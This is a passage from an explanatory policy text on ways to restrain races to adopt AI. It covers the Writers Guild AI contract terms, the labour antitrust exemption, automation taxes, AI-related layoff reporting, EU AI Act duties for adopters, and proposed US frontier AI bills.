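Unions can negotiate a rule for a whole industry. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days. Fortune (2023) reports that no issue resonated more during the strike than AI in script writing. Writers feared that studios would have AI generate a first draft and then pay a person much less just to revise it, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

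The contract that ended the strike stopped studios from saving money by hiring writers to rewrite AI drafts. Suppose a first draft costs 100 and a rewrite costs 40. Without the contract, a studio could give a writer an AI draft and pay 40. Under the rules in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay, so the studio has to pay 100. Every studio that signed is bound by the same rule, so none can undercut the others by calling a first draft a rewrite.

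Under the contract, a writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. The company must also tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. Without that duty, a writer might never know about a breach. The guild asks members to report such cases, and arbitrators decide claims under the contract.

The 2026 contract keeps all of these terms and runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of voting members approved it. Companies must now notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but WGA's summary mentions no duty to pay.

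The contract also sets a higher minimum fee, $57,500 for a high-budget film, when a company hires a writer to replace all or nearly all of a script. This makes it less profitable to present new writing as a rewrite, whether a person or an AI wrote the original.

Other Hollywood unions negotiated their own terms in 2026. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise play must bargain with the actors' union, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Under the directors' contract, employers pay for AI training. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that more than 90% of the actors who voted approved their contract, although only about 19% of those eligible voted.

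These contracts show that fierce competitors can accept and renew a common limit on AI, but they are much weaker evidence that such limits save jobs. The WGA says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of writing jobs, and a studio can comply with the limits while ordering fewer scripts. Four years is also a long time to leave most AI terms unchanged. The guild accepted a longer contract than usual to get more money for its health fund, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

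### Why unions may do what firms may not

If the studios had privately agreed to limit AI scripts, they would have risked an antitrust suit like the one against the AI developers. American law treats labour agreements differently. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity and that antitrust law does not forbid unions. Later laws protected strikes and required employers to bargain with unions that represent their workers. A single writer has little power against a studio, and collective bargaining would be impossible if courts treated a common wage demand as price-fixing.

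The protection also covers employers who bargain as a group. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), American football clubs had jointly set the pay of reserve players at $1,000 a week after talks with the players' union broke down. The Supreme Court ruled that the players couldn't sue under antitrust law, because the clubs' decision resulted from lawful bargaining. The studios likewise negotiate with the WGA through a single association.

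This exemption has limits. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep equipment made elsewhere out of the city. Studios and writers can agree on how AI affects writers' pay and work, but an agreement to fix the price of streaming subscriptions wouldn't be exempt even if a union signed it.

The exemption doesn't help most workers either. Only about 6% of US private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. Independent freelancers, including many who compete for coding jobs online, generally can't set their prices together without risking an antitrust case.

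### Taxing replaced work

An automation tax would apply directly to firms that automate, charging each firm an amount equal to the sales its rivals lose because of its job cuts. Politicians have discussed simpler versions for years. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot that does a person's job should be taxed at a similar level to that person, and the European Parliament voted down a proposed robot tax the same year. South Korea cut a tax break for companies that invest in automation, which discourages automation somewhat but doesn't tax companies for replacing workers. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large American companies.

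One objection to taxing companies for replacing workers with machines is that nobody can say exactly how many workers a machine has replaced. Suppose an insurer has 100 people who handle 1,000 claims a week. A year after it adopts AI, 80 people handle 2,000. The insurer has 20 fewer staff, but without AI it would have needed 200 people to handle that many claims, so the software arguably does the work of 120. If the 20 retired, the insurer can say that it replaced nobody. The tax bill could be based on 0, 20 or 120 workers. A cut in payroll taxes would avoid this problem, because the government would need to know only how many people the insurer employs.

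Another objection is that firms may move the work abroad. In the example with ten firms, the right tax was 0.315 of a worker's wage for each automated task. If a firm could run its software from another country for an extra 0.2 of a wage per task, it would do so to avoid the tax. It would then automate 46.5% of its tasks instead of the intended 35%, and the government would collect nothing to help displaced workers. Digital work such as claims handling is easier to move than a warehouse or a restaurant, so the tax might fall mostly on businesses that can't leave.

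### Notices of layoffs

Governments could at least find out how many jobs AI replaces. In the United States, federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to say whether AI was the reason. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notice form in 2025. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on AI-related layoffs and jobs left unfilled because of AI.

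A notice doesn't make it less profitable to replace a worker, so it can't stop a race. It could provide the figures needed for a tax and show workers and unions where cuts are likely. But the employer decides what counts as AI-related. A company that wants to impress investors, as Block may have done, has reason to credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears a tax or bad publicity has reason to blame weak sales. The question about unfilled jobs matters most, since AI seems to slow hiring more than it causes layoffs, but the answers to it are also the hardest to check.

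### What EU law asks of adopters

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers adopters as well as developers. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include choosing job applicants, evaluating employees and deciding who gets a loan. An adopter that uses AI for these purposes must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its records. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

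These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on employers using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

A large company that breaks the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a bank with €1 billion in revenue, the maximum is €30 million. If the bank could save €300,000 by skipping the required oversight, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cancel out the saving. But regulators have to discover the breach first, and they may impose a much smaller fine.

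The Act regulates how companies use AI but doesn't limit how fast they adopt it, so a bank can automate lending as quickly as it likes if it meets the requirements. The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling ordinary insurance claims, so the two insurers that each skip a month of testing could largely escape the requirements.

### The American bills on frontier AI

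In the United States, the main proposals for binding rules on the most capable models would apply only to developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

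The bills differ in how much they would restrain a race:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

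The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the shared limits that Amodei wanted. If the government set the pace, developers wouldn't need a private agreement that could expose them to an antitrust suit. Government inspectors could also discover breaches sooner than rivals could. But most of the Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, long enough for developers to release several new models.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed it at the few companies that build the most advanced models. The July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), has audit and incident-reporting requirements that vary with a developer's size. A local accounting firm that uses Claude would have no duties under such a law. A slower release would delay the next model for every adopter at once, but they could still compete using the models they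 already have.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), campaign groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute ask for mandatory standards and independent audits. They say voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

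### The case against binding everyone

A rule can stop a race that benefits customers. In the two-firm output example, the firms might break a promise to each other to avoid the cost-cutting tool, and their customers would benefit, but a well-enforced ban would last. This objection is much weaker against a rule that every insurer must test its claims system for a month. Customers would wait slightly longer for lower premiums, but insurers would be less likely to refuse their valid claims. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to target the harmful part of a race instead of adoption itself, though they may not know in advance which part that is.

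Rules can also protect established competitors, as ICLR's submission limits for 2027 do. An established researcher may submit 20 papers, but people who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one unless they have a co-author who has. The limits may keep out a lot of careless work, but they also hold back a talented newcomer who has two good papers and no such co-author. Duties that grow with a company's size, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, have the opposite weakness because they require less of small developers, who can also build something dangerous.

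The most serious problem is competition from companies that a rule doesn't cover. A firm that has to hold back while its rival rushes does worse than it would if both were free to rush. A studio bound by the writers' contract, for example, competes with producers who never signed it. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying rules to everything sold in a market, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, so a bank can't escape the rules on lending to Europeans by running its software abroad.

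That approach doesn't help a European company compete in countries without such rules, and it doesn't limit how fast developers elsewhere improve their models. The United States could keep a foreign model off its own market, but American developers would still compete with that model everywhere else. The last step in Amodei's plan for slower development was therefore an understanding between governments. Governments have no regulator above them to punish one that rushes.
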